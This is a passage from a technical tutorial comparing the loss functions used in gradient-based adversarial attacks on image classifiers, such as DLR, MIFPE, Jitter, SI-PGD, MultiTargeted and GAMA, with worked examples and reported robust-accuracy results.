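The attack raises the second class's logit, as it does under the margin loss, but it divides the downward push between the true class and the third class, with a share λ falling on the third. When the top two classes are nearly tied, λ is close to 0 and the direction is almost that of the margin loss. When the true class is far ahead, λ is close to 1. With logits of 20, 1 and 0, λ is 0.95, so 95% of the downward push falls on the third class, which is not an obstacle to the attack.

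Croce and Hein describe the denominator of the DLR loss as a bias towards changing the decision, because the loss favours points where the top two classes are close and the third is well behind. That is true of the loss value, but far from the boundary the attack can also raise the loss by separating the second class from the third. In Robey and colleagues' classifier, where those two classes start with equal logits, the first DLR step only separates them and does not lower the true class's logit. Later steps turn towards misclassification. Treating the denominator as a constant when differentiating would restore the direction of the margin's gradient.

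### The targeted form

For a chosen wrong class t, Croce and Hein use

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The same proof applies, since a constant added to every logit still cancels in the denominator. The denominator includes the fourth logit because the target may rank third. If the denominator were still z_π1 − z_π3, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator identical, and the loss would again be stuck at −1. Using the fourth logit alone would cause the same problem for targets in fourth place. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids both cases but requires a model with at least four classes.

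A positive value means that the target class t scores higher than the true class, so the model misclassifies the input, though possibly as a class other than t. A negative value doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because a third class may score highest. To measure robust accuracy, the attacker can check the predicted class.

### The probability margin loss

Xie and colleagues returned to probabilities with the loss

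PM = p_max − p_y

where p_max is the largest wrong-class probability. Softmax keeps the classes in order, so this loss is also positive exactly when the model errs. Unlike the logit margin, it stays between −1 and 1, and every logit affects it through the sum in the softmax denominator.

The gradient follows from the rule that ∇p = p∇(log p):

∇PM = p_max ∇(log p_max) − p_y ∇(log p_y)

The untargeted cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. A targeted cross-entropy attack on the leading wrong class maximises log p_max. Calling these L_CE and L_T gives

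∇PM = p_y ∇L_CE + p_max ∇L_T

Adding the two losses with equal weights gives log p_max − log p_y, which equals the ordinary margin, z_max − z_y. The probability margin therefore combines the same two gradients as the margin loss, but gives more weight to the untargeted one while the model classifies the input correctly. Xie and colleagues infer from this that their loss should be more effective than the margin. The algebra shows only that the gradient direction differs, and whether it is better depends on the model.

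The attack pushes toward many wrong classes early on and concentrates on one near the boundary. Collecting the terms for each wrong class shows why. The leading wrong class is raised relative to the true class with weight p_max(1 + p_y − p_max), and every other wrong class i with weight p_i(p_y − p_max). At the start of an attack on a confident model, these weights are close to 2p_max and p_i, so the direction is that of cross-entropy with the leading wrong class counted twice. As p_max approaches p_y, the other weights shrink to zero and the direction becomes that of the margin.

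The probability margin's gradient also vanishes when the model is very confident. With logits of 20, 1 and 0, p_max is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ and the leading rival's weight is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. That is only twice its weight under cross-entropy, while under the logit margin its weight would be 1. The probability margin also has the same rounding and underflow problems as cross-entropy, at about the same logit gaps.

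Carlini and Wagner's f2, a clipped, targeted version of the probability margin loss, was among the worst of their seven objectives. But Xie and colleagues found that the probability margin beat cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR on leading models from RobustBench. These results are compatible because the attacks and models differed. Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks, which are often extremely confident, with a method that needed the gradient to stay roughly the same size throughout. Xie and colleagues attacked adversarially trained models using sign steps, which ignore the gradient's size. Adversarially trained models tend to be less confident, as were two of the three defended models that Yu and Xu examined.

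### The losses compared on one set of logits

Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 4, 3 and 1, and the first class is the true one. The probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. For DLR, λ is 1/3 and the denominator is 3. The derivatives of each loss with respect to the logits are:

| Loss | z_1 (true class) | z_2 | z_3 | Rate of change when all logits grow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
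| Cross-entropy | −0.29 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| DLR | −0.22 | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Probability margin | −0.39 | 0.38 | 0.02 | −0.42 |

The three derivatives in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, because adding the same constant to every logit changes none of these losses. The last column is the sum of each derivative times its logit, which is zero only for DLR. The other losses rise when all the logits shrink by the same factor, so an attack can increase them without bringing the model closer to changing its decision.

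All four losses lower the true class's logit and raise the second. Cross-entropy and the probability margin also raise the third, while the margin leaves it unchanged and DLR lowers it. A pixel's derivative is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the rate at which the pixel changes that logit. If brightening a pixel raises only the third logit, a sign step on cross-entropy or the probability margin brightens the pixel, one on DLR darkens it, and one on the margin leaves it unchanged.

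### Whether ignoring the other logits matters

Xie and colleagues object that the margin uses only two logits and DLR only three. On ImageNet models with 1,000 classes, the margin's gradient leaves out 998 of them at any one step. Yu and Xu found that attacks on one defended model grew stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient, which is consistent with this objection.

Only one wrong class has to overtake the correct class for the attack to succeed. Spreading the push across the other wrong classes can waste effort, since they don't affect the decision. The margin loss is recomputed with the largest wrong-class logit at every step, so if another class moves into second place, the attack switches to it.

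This reply is right about what counts as success, but the wrong class with the highest logit may not be the easiest to raise. Suppose the logits are again 4, 3 and 1, and the attacker can move the image by up to four units in l2 distance. Moving one unit in one direction raises the second logit by 0.1, and moving one unit in a perpendicular direction raises the third by 1. Neither move changes the first logit. The attacker would have to move the image ten units for the second logit to match the first, which is over the limit, but only three units for the third to match it.

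The margin attack targets the second class throughout and fails, even after using all four units to raise that class's logit to 3.4. DLR does worse because its strongest effect is to lower the logit of the third class, the only class an attack can reach within the limit. Cross-entropy gives the third class a small weight, but that class's logit responds so much faster that it largely determines the step. The logit rises by about 0.8 per unit at first and faster later, so the cross-entropy attack succeeds.

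A margin attack aimed at the third class from the start would succeed after three units. But the attacker can't tell from the starting logits which class to aim at, and so may have to try several wrong classes in turn.

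## Rescaling the logits and stopping the gradient

Cross-entropy pushes the image towards every wrong class, while the margin loss pushes it only towards the wrong class with the highest logit. An attacker can move between the two by multiplying all the logits by a positive number c, the scale factor, before computing cross-entropy. Several attack losses recompute c at every step from the current logits. Their designers must decide whether to treat c as a constant when computing the gradient, and the wrong choice can stop or reverse the attack.

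### What the scale factor changes

If c is a constant, the gradient of cross-entropy on the scaled logits is

∇CE(cz) = c(1 − p_y) · Σ_(i≠y) w_i ∇(z_i − z_y), where w_i = e^(c·z_i) / Σ_(j≠y) e^(c·z_j)

Here p_y is the probability of the true class after scaling. The factor c(1 − p_y) sets only the gradient's length, and the weights w_i set its direction. For logits of 4, 3 and 1, where the first class is the true one, they change with c as follows:

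| c | Weight of class 2 | Weight of class 3 | c(1 − p_y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0005 |

As c grows, the wrong class with the highest logit takes all the weight, and the gradient's direction becomes that of the margin loss. As c approaches zero, all the wrong classes count equally, and the attack raises their average logit relative to the true class. The gradient becomes very small at both extremes.

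Scaling the logits can't change the gradient's direction when there is only one wrong class, or when all the wrong classes have the same logit. In Robey and colleagues' two-input classifier, the two wrong classes have equal logits along the whole path of the cross-entropy attack, so each has a weight of one half whatever c is, and the attack still fails.

A large c does help with the other problem Robey and colleagues identified, where a correct prediction has a higher loss than a wrong one. In the earlier example, the wrong prediction (0.49, 0.51, 0) has a higher loss than the correct one (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) once c exceeds about 10. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy ranks points more and more like the margin does as c grows. But multiplying the logits by 10 also makes the gaps between them ten times as large, which brings a confident model closer to underflow.

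### The MIFPE loss

Yu and Xu choose c so that the gap between the two largest logits always has the same size after scaling. They call the loss MIFPE, for minimising the impact of floating-point errors:

```
function MIFPE(z, y, T = 1):
    first, second = the two largest entries of z
    gap = detach(first - second)
    c = T / gap
    return cross_entropy(c * z, y)
```

Calling "detach" on the gap stops gradients from flowing through it, so c acts as a constant. The targeted version uses the same c and returns the negative cross-entropy for the target class.

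With T = 1, logits of 20, 1 and 0 become about 1.05, 0.05 and 0. The probability of the true class drops from almost exactly 1 to 0.58, and the gradient is no longer close to underflowing. For any correctly classified image in a ten-class problem, the scaled probability of the true class lies between 0.23, when all nine wrong classes tie, and 0.73, when one wrong class has a much higher logit than the other eight, so it can't round to 1.

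Rescaling also changes the class weights. For logits of 20, 1 and 0, with the first belonging to the true class, the leading wrong class has a weight of 0.73 under cross-entropy but only 0.51 under MIFPE, because c is about 0.05. If the attack lowers the true class's logit to 1.1, the gap shrinks to 0.1, c rises to 10 and the leading wrong class takes nearly all the weight. A MIFPE attack on a confident model therefore starts by pushing towards all the wrong classes and ends by following the margin's gradient. The probability margin loss of Xie and colleagues shifts in a similar way, but its gradient can underflow at the start.

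Yu and Xu set T to about 1 based on a calculation for a two-class problem in half precision. They varied T while keeping the image and logits fixed, and found that the relative error of the gradient was lowest near T = 1. They also note that changing T alters how many logits contribute to the gradient, so T affects the gradient's direction as well as its accuracy.

### What the stop-gradient does

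On a two-class model, MIFPE doesn't work at all without the stop-gradient. If r is the wrong class, the difference between the scaled logits is

T(z_y − z_r) / |z_y − z_r|

This equals T when the model is right and −T when it is wrong. With T = 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.31, for every correct answer and log(1 + e), or 1.31, for every error. Dividing by the gap has turned the surrogate back into the yes-or-no function it was supposed to replace, so the gradient is exactly zero in any precision.

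With the stop-gradient, the gradient for a correctly classified image is (T/Δ)(1 − p_y)∇(z_r − z_y), where Δ is the gap. For T = 1, the factor 1 − p_y is always 0.27. This gradient is a positive multiple of the margin loss's gradient, so PGD takes the same sign steps with either loss.

With three classes, leaving out the stop-gradient sends the attack the wrong way. Suppose the logits are again 4, 3 and 1, with the first class true and T = 1. The loss is

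log(1 + e^(−1) + e^(−r)), where r = (z_1 − z_3) / (z_1 − z_2) = 3

The second term is constant, so the loss can rise only if r falls. Raising z_1 adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator, which lowers r because r is greater than 1. Lowering z_2 increases only the denominator, which also lowers r. Following this gradient therefore raises the logit of the true class and lowers that of the highest-scoring wrong class. The same happens for every correctly classified image where some wrong class scores below the highest-scoring one.

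The derivatives at these logits, with and without the stop-gradient, are:

| Loss | z_1 (true class) | z_2 | z_3 | Computed rate of change when all logits grow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIFPE with stop-gradient | −0.29 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| MIFPE without it | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0 |
| DLR with stop-gradient | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| DLR without it | −0.22 | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0 |

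The first row matches ordinary cross-entropy because the gap happens to be 1. The usual DLR loss has no stop-gradient. Detaching its denominator doesn't change the loss value, but it makes the gradient point in the same direction as the margin loss's, so a sign step is the same for both losses.

The stop-gradient also removes some protection. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the value of either loss, but with the stop-gradient both computed gradients still point partly towards smaller logits. This doesn't matter if a model multiplies its logits by a fixed number, because MIFPE takes the same steps as before. If the multiplier varies from image to image, both gradients have the same weakness as the gradient of the margin loss. Ordinary DLR avoids this weakness by differentiating through its denominator.

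### A loss value that does not measure progress

PGD uses only the gradient, but APGD also uses the loss value to set its step size. With two classes, the MIFPE loss takes only the values 0.31 and 1.31. Until the model misclassifies the input, no step raises the loss except by rounding error. APGD therefore halves its step size at all eight checkpoints, from 2ε down to ε/128. It also returns to the starting point at each halving if it resolves ties for the highest loss in favor of the earlier point.

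With more classes the value varies, but it may fall as the attack gets closer to success. With T = 1, logits of 4, 3 and 1 give a loss of 0.35. If the attack brings them to 3.6, 3.5 and 1, the gap between the top two shrinks from 1 to 0.1, but the loss falls to 0.31. APGD would count those steps as failures. The loss can also be higher for a correct answer than for an error. In a ten-class problem, it is 1.46 when the true class leads nine tied rivals, and 1.31 when one rival leads the true class and the rest are far behind.

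In their main comparisons, Yu and Xu avoid the problem by shrinking the step size on a fixed schedule that ignores the loss. They also report that MIFPE improved on DLR inside APGD for a ten-class model, so a better direction can outweigh a badly chosen step size. An attacker could also take the gradient from MIFPE and give APGD the margin as its loss value.

A near tie between the top two logits causes a different problem. Since c is T divided by the gap, it grows without bound as the gap closes, and a gap of 0.001 gives c = 1,000. A large c doesn't affect a sign step, but with Adam one very large gradient can dominate the running averages for many steps. Rounding also makes small gaps inaccurate. Single precision stores numbers between 2 and 4 at intervals of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which can noticeably change a gap of 10⁻⁶ between two logits in that range. If the two logits round to the same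 number, the code divides by zero. Setting a minimum gap can prevent this.

### Deriving the factor in T-MIFPE

Yu objected that T = 1 had only experimental support and set out to derive the best value. The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, replaces T with a factor t* that the attack recomputes before every step.

The derivation for an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded starts by numbering the logits from largest to smallest, so that z_1 belongs to the true class. The gradient of the scaled cross-entropy can then be written as

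c(1 − p_1)∇(z_2 − z_1) + c(1 − p_1 − p_2)∇(z_3 − z_2) + …

where the probabilities are those after scaling. The first term contains the gradient of the margin, so Yu looks for the c that makes this term most accurate. The analysis assumes that floating-point arithmetic adds an error of at most ε_max, with a fixed value of 2^(−10), 2^(−23) or 2^(−52) for half, single and double precision. The relative error is then at most

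ε_max / ( c(1 − p_1) · |∇(z_2 − z_1)| )

Neither ε_max nor the logit gradients depend on c, so the bound is smallest where g = c(1 − p_1) is largest. To find that point, let

B = Σ_j e^(c(z_j − z_1)) and S = Σ_j (z_j − z_1) e^(c(z_j − z_1))

with both sums over all the classes. Then p_1 = 1/B, and S is the derivative of B with respect to c. Differentiating g gives

g' = (B² − B + cS) / B²

This is zero when c = B(B − 1)/(−S). Since c = t/Δ, the corresponding value of t is

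t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

If all n wrong classes have the same logit, this simplifies to t = 1 + n·e^(−t). The solution is about 1.28 for two classes (n = 1), 2.10 for ten classes and 5.42 for 1,000. For logits of 4, 3 and 1, t* is about 1.15. Replacing T = 1 with this value raises the leading rival's weight only from 0.88 to 0.91, so the two losses would usually produce very similar steps. Yu describes the measured gains over MIFPE as modest.

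The formula for t* has t on both sides, because B and S both contain c, which depends on t. Yu calls B² − B + cS a linear function of t, which would be true only if B and S were constants. Substituting t = 1 into the right-hand side gives 4.31 for ten classes with nine tied, about twice the correct value. For 1,000 classes with 999 tied, it gives about 368, far beyond the gap at which single precision underflows. Repeating the substitution in the ten-class case eventually gives results that alternate between about 1.25 and 3.57 instead of converging. A numerical search for the peak of g finds the correct value, and the plots in the paper mark t* at such peaks.

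The function g may also have more than one peak. Suppose one wrong class is 1 below the true class and 1,000 others are 50 below it. Then g has a local maximum of 0.093 near c = 0.12 and a higher one of 0.28 near c = 1.28, with a minimum between them. All three points satisfy the equation for t*, so a solver may return the wrong one. The attack would then go in a very different direction, because the 1,000 distant classes together have about 74% of the weight at the lower peak and practically none at the higher one.

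Yu treats a targeted attack that has succeeded in the same way as an untargeted one that has not. For a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the corresponding factor keeps growing with t without peaking, so the paper uses the largest t that keeps the target's probability from underflowing, with a minimum of 1. If the target ranks second, t* is 103.28 in single precision, and the loss effectively becomes a margin between the target and the leading class. Yu uses a similar rule for an untargeted attack that has already succeeded. The experiments cover only untargeted attacks, so the rules for targeted ones remain untested.

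### Whether the error has a fixed size

Maximising g minimises the relative error only if the absolute error stays the same as the gradient grows. Floating-point rounding errors usually grow with the numbers, since each error is at most a fixed fraction of the number being rounded, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. Doubling every term of a gradient changes only the stored exponents and leaves the relative errors unchanged, unless a number overflows or underflows. The factor c in front of 1 − p_1 therefore adds no accuracy by itself.

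A fixed absolute error does fit the subtraction 1 − p_1, because single precision stores any p_1 between 0.5 and 1 to within about 3 × 10⁻⁸, however close it is to 1. But the software normally multiplies by c after the subtraction, which scales the error and the term equally. The relative error is then proportional to 1/(1 − p_1), which keeps falling as c decreases towards zero, so this model has no optimum near c = 1.

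The assumption also fits very small numbers, because floating-point formats space their smallest values evenly. In half precision, this applies to values below about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which small gradients can easily reach. That may be why Yu and Xu found that the half-precision error rose again as T fell below 1. In single precision, it applies to values below about 10⁻³⁸.

In two of the three models that Yu and Xu plotted, every gap is below 10. Even at a gap of 10, rounding p_1 in single precision changes 1 − p_1 by less than 0.1% if there is one close rival. An error that small can reverse the sign of a pixel's derivative only if the contributions from the different logits almost cancel. By comparison, changing c from 1 to 0.1 in the example with logits 4, 3 and 1 moves a third of the total weight from one class to another. This suggests that MIFPE's advantage on models with gaps below 10 comes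 mainly from the direction of its gradient. Experiments that vary the scale and the precision separately can test this.

### Jitter

In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found that logits can be too small as well as too large for a cross-entropy attack. They examined 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. One had very large logits, and two had logits so close to zero that the highest probability they gave any class on any image was below 0.51. Standard cross-entropy attacks substantially overestimated the robustness of all three.

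Their loss, Jitter, first divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, written ‖z‖_∞, and multiplies them by 10:

q = softmax(10 · z / ‖z‖_∞)

Jitter then measures the Euclidean distance between q plus random noise and the correct label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The noise changes the emphasis on each class from step to step, which steers the attack toward different wrong classes. Once the model misclassifies the image, Jitter also divides the loss by the size of the change to the image, which favors smaller changes but does not affect robust accuracy.

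Jitter rescales the logits so that the largest absolute value is constant, whereas MIFPE holds the gap between the top two logits constant. Under Jitter, logits of 4, 3 and 1 become 10, 7.5 and 2.5. Adding 100 to all three original logits leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the scaled gap falls from 2.5 to about 0.1 and the loss rises. Jitter's published pseudocode has no stop-gradient on ‖z‖_∞, so an attack can increase the loss just by raising all the logits together. If the largest absolute value belongs to a negative logit, as with 4, 3 and −8, the attack can also increase the loss by lowering that logit, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. MIFPE avoids both effects because it scales by the difference between the top two logits, which does not depend on the other logits or change under a common shift.

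With a Euclidean distance in place of cross-entropy, some correct predictions still have a higher loss than wrong ones. The noise-free distance is 0.81 for the correct prediction q = (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and 0.72 for the wrong prediction q = (0.49, 0.51, 0). This difference is smaller than under cross-entropy.

Schwinn and colleagues tested the parts of Jitter separately on a defence by Jin and Rinard, one of the two models with very small logits. They used APGD throughout:

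| Attack loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy with scaled logits | 18.29% |
| Euclidean distance with scaled logits | 18.13% |
| Euclidean distance with scaled logits and noise | 7.54% |

Scaling alone lowered apparent robustness by 34 points. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss had changed too little from one step to the next before scaling. The drop could also come from the class weights. When the logits are nearly equal, cross-entropy pushes towards all nine wrong classes almost equally, and enlarging the logits concentrates the push on the leading ones. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because APGD uses both the loss value and the gradient. Underflow of e^(−Δ) can't explain the drop, since the original logits were close to zero and scaling made them larger.

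### Replacing logits with angles

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, remove the scale inside the network's last layer. This layer receives a list of features h and computes each logit as

z_k = ‖W_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k + b_k

where W_k is the weight vector for class k, θ_k is the angle between W_k and h, and b_k is a constant called the bias. Their attack, SI-PGD, discards the two lengths and the bias and applies cross-entropy to 15 · cos θ_k. Multiplying the model's logits by a positive constant leaves the angles, and so the attack, unchanged. (The "scale-invariant" method in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) is unrelated. It averages over copies of the image with reduced pixel values so that adversarial examples transfer better to other models.)

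Xu and colleagues offer a proof that their gradient can't vanish. It relies on cosines lying between −1 and 1, so two cosines differ by at most 2 and, with two classes, the true class's probability is at most 0.88. But the attack multiplies the cosines by 15, which allows differences of up to 30, well above the 16.64 at which single precision can round the probability to 1. The proof also covers only the coefficients from cross-entropy, and the gradients of the cosines themselves could still be zero.

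Discarding the lengths and biases, unlike multiplying by c, can change which class comes first. Suppose the features have length 10, the true class has a weight vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and another class has a weight vector of length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.8. Without biases, their logits are 5 and 4, so the model classifies the input correctly. The other class already has the higher cosine, and the attack may keep increasing its loss without reversing the order of the logits.

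On seven defended CIFAR-10 models, a single 20-step run of SI-PGD gave robust accuracies 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than PGD with cross-entropy, but only 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than PGD with the margin loss. Rescaling the logits by a constant doesn't change the sign steps of the margin loss either, so most of SI-PGD's gain over cross-entropy doesn't require angles.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to separate classes by angle, and their attack, SI-PGD, was weaker than the margin loss on several of them. As they raised the multiplier on the cosines in training from 10 to 60, robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 58.5% under SI-PGD but went from about 50% to 49% under AutoAttack. Training on the same quantity that SI-PGD uses made it less informative about robustness.

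### Temperature scaling for quantised networks

Quantised networks save memory and computation by restricting their weights to a few values. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied the extreme case, binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1. These networks looked unusually robust to PGD with cross-entropy, even after 20 random starts. But adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled them more often than a direct attack did, which is a sign of gradient masking.

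To repair the attack, Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the logits by a positive number β before the softmax, a method known as temperature scaling. They write the input gradient as

(p − Y) · βJ

where p contains the scaled probabilities, Y is the label vector and J, the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel value. If β is very large and the model is right, p − Y vanishes. If β is close to zero, βJ vanishes. This is the same conflict that gives g its peak in T-MIFPE, and they propose two ways to balance it:

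- Network Jacobian scaling sets β to 1 divided by the average singular value of J, a measure of how strongly changes to the image affect the logits. If this leaves the true class's probability too close to 1, a second rule reduces β. In a ten-class problem with their settings, that rule limits the scaled difference between the largest and smallest logits to about 6.8.
- Hessian norm scaling searches a grid for the β that maximises the overall size of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the image. A large value means that the gradient responds strongly to small changes in the image.

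The Hessian method chooses β once for each image, before the first PGD step, and keeps it fixed. It therefore needs no stop-gradient, and the loss values at different steps remain comparable, as APGD requires. However, β can't adapt when the attack changes the logit gap.

On a binary-weight ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD left a robust accuracy of 26.98%, and both methods reduced it to zero. On a VGG-16 network with binary weights and activations, they reduced it from 78.01% to 0.02% or less. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so Gupta and Ajanthan conclude that scaling made some zero entries nonzero. Changing β also changes the class weights, so some signs may have flipped. PGD with DLR also reached zero on the binary-weight ResNet-18, but on the version with binary activations it left 4.57%, while the scaled attacks left at most 0.04%.

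A badly chosen scaling factor can make cross-entropy a weaker attack loss. On an adversarially trained network with ordinary weights, fixing β at 0.1 raised the measured robust accuracy from 48.73% to 61.27%, while the two adaptive methods gave 47.17% and 48.54%. Multiplying the logits by 0.1 makes underflow less likely, yet the attack became weaker. The class weights are a more natural explanation, because a factor of 0.1 makes the weights on the nine wrong classes almost equal.

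## Attacks that use several targets or several losses

An attack's search can stop at a peak of the loss where the model is still right. To address this, an attacker can use random restarts, repeat the search with a different target class, or change the loss partway through. Changing the target or the loss may help because the new loss gives better search directions, or only because it gives the attack another attempt. Comparing attacks that compute the same number of gradients helps to separate these explanations.

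### Why a search stops at the wrong peak

Suppose a model has three classes and its input is a single number, which the attacker may shift by any s between −1 and 1. The two wrong classes lead the true class by

s − 1.2 and −1.4s − 1.2

Both wrong classes start 1.2 behind the correct class. The margin loss is the larger of their two leads over the correct class, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at s = 0. A search that starts to the right of that point climbs to s = 1, where the loss is −0.2 and the model is still right, while one that starts to the left climbs to s = −1, where the loss is 0.2 and the model is wrong. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who instead maximises each lead in a separate search always succeeds in two searches.

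The example follows one by Gowal and colleagues, who also give a harder case in which two random starts succeed only 25% of the time. Their remedy, MultiTargeted, maximises the difference z_t − z_y and picks a new wrong class t at each restart. Robey and colleagues' BETA later used the same differences. On a linear model, each difference is a linear function of the input, so every local maximum within a convex set such as the l-infinity ball is also a global maximum. One run per wrong class therefore finds an adversarial example if there is one. Even on a linear model, cross-entropy and the margin loss can have several local maxima at the edge of the set, because they are convex functions of the input.

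Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a one-dimensional input. MultiTargeted found an adversarial example for every input that had one. Ordinary PGD with two random starts found one for 96.16% of these inputs, and for 92.39% of those where only one of the two wrong classes was reachable.

Starting the attack from more points doesn't help if the loss is highest at an input the model classifies correctly, as happens with cross-entropy on Robey and colleagues' two-input classifier. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives another example, a single-layer network with three classes.

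### One run for each wrong class

Real networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not hold for them. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD using the same number of gradient evaluations. They tuned PGD's optimiser, step size and loss by grid search but gave MultiTargeted one fixed configuration, which if anything favoured PGD.

| Defended model | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
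|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted's improvement of about half a point over PGD can't come from extra attempts, because PGD had just as many. PGD's results stopped improving as Gowal and colleagues added restarts, and MultiTargeted with one run per class beat PGD with hundreds of restarts.

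On MNIST, PGD did slightly better than MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network's gradients vary much more within the allowed set, so each loss has many local peaks and the number of starting points matters more than the choice of target. On a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, MultiTargeted was stronger.

On three ImageNet models, MultiTargeted beat PGD with the same amount of computation while targeting only the two highest-scoring of the 999 wrong classes. Under PGD, a network with added denoising layers had looked more robust than the standard version, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust.

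### Choosing the targets

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this shortcut to build a faster attack in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. Their minimum-margin attack ranks the wrong classes by their probabilities on the original image and keeps only the top three or five, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes. It then maximises z_t − z_y for each of these classes in turn and stops as soon as one run succeeds.

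They tested the parts on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. With 20 steps of fixed size 2/255 in each run, the results were:

| Loss | Most gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 49.36% |
| Margin | 20 | 48.48% |
| z_t − z_y, three targets | 60 | 46.92% |
| z_t − z_y, nine targets | 180 | 46.43% |

The first three targets lower robust accuracy by about 1.6 points and the other six by only 0.5, but adding targets also uses more gradients. Two other results from the same experiments give a fairer comparison. Ten steps towards each of three targets, at most 30 gradients, left robust accuracy at 47.70%, while a single run of 40 smaller steps on the margin loss left it at 48.45%. Three short searches towards different targets were thus more effective than one longer search. (The paper prints 46.70% for the three-target attack, but the differences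 listed beside it imply 47.70%.)

Gao and colleagues' full attack also uses APGD's rule for setting the step size. On the same network, the three-target version took 126 seconds and left robust accuracy at 46.69%, while AutoAttack with its targeted components took 5,970 seconds and left it at 46.12%. Some of the time saved comes from using 20 steps per run instead of 100 and from leaving out Square Attack and FAB. With nine targets and 100 steps, the minimum-margin attack took 1,421 seconds and left 46.11%. The three-target version did less well on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where it left 49.15% against AutoAttack's 47.36%.

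They also compared several losses with the same targets and number of steps, so that only the loss varied. Out of 10,000 test images, the attack succeeded on 5,219 with the plain difference z_t − z_y, 5,172 with the difference between the two probabilities, and 5,078 with targeted DLR. Only two of the images on which targeted DLR succeeded were not also successes for the plain difference, which succeeded on 143 others. Each run had 20 fixed steps, so the ranking might differ under APGD.

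### An extra term that fades

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, try to find a promising wrong class without attacking each one separately. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

p_max − p_y + λ · ‖p(x') − p(x)‖²

The first two terms form the probability margin, which Xie and colleagues later used on its own. The last term is the squared Euclidean distance between the model's probabilities for the altered image x' and the original x. The weight λ falls steadily to zero, so by the end the attack maximises only the probability margin.

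Differentiating the extra term gives

2λ · Σ_i (p_i(x') − p_i(x)) ∇p_i(x')

Each class's weight depends on how far its probability has moved from its original value. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, where the first class is the true one, and a random start changes them to 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13. The differences are −0.10, 0.02 and 0.08, so the third class gets four times the weight of the second, although the second is still more probable. This weighting amounts to a guess that the class whose probability has risen most so far will be the easiest to reach. At the original image every difference is zero, so the term's gradient is zero too, and GAMA therefore first shifts each pixel value by either +ε or −ε at random.

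Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)², which has a low peak of 1 at x = −1 and a higher one of about 5.8 near x = 1.4. A search that starts at −2 stops at the low peak. Adding (x + 2)² removes that peak, and the search continues to about 1.7. As the added term fades, the search moves back to the high peak. The added term helps here because it grows with distance from the start, and the higher peak is farther away.

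GAMA needs only one gradient per step, regardless of the number of classes. Its loss also changes throughout the early steps, which may help on its own.

### Switching between ordinary losses

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, test this by switching between standard losses. Their attack runs PGD on one loss for half of its 100 steps, then continues from the same point with another. They also tried the obvious alternatives on 15 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, always with 100 gradients per image. Averaging their results over the models gives:

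| Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 100 steps | 58.47% |
| Margin, 100 steps | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum of both losses, 100 steps (better of two weightings) | 56.87% |
| Margin for 50 steps, then cross-entropy for 50 | 56.20% |
| 50 steps on each loss, both from the original image | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy for 50 steps, then margin for 50 | 55.80% |

Two separate half-length runs with different losses beat a full-length run with the margin loss by 0.87 points. Starting the second run where the cross-entropy run stopped, instead of at the original image, adds another 0.28 points on average, with gains of 0.11 to 0.46 points across all 15 models. About three quarters of the total advantage over the margin loss therefore comes from making a second attempt with a different loss.

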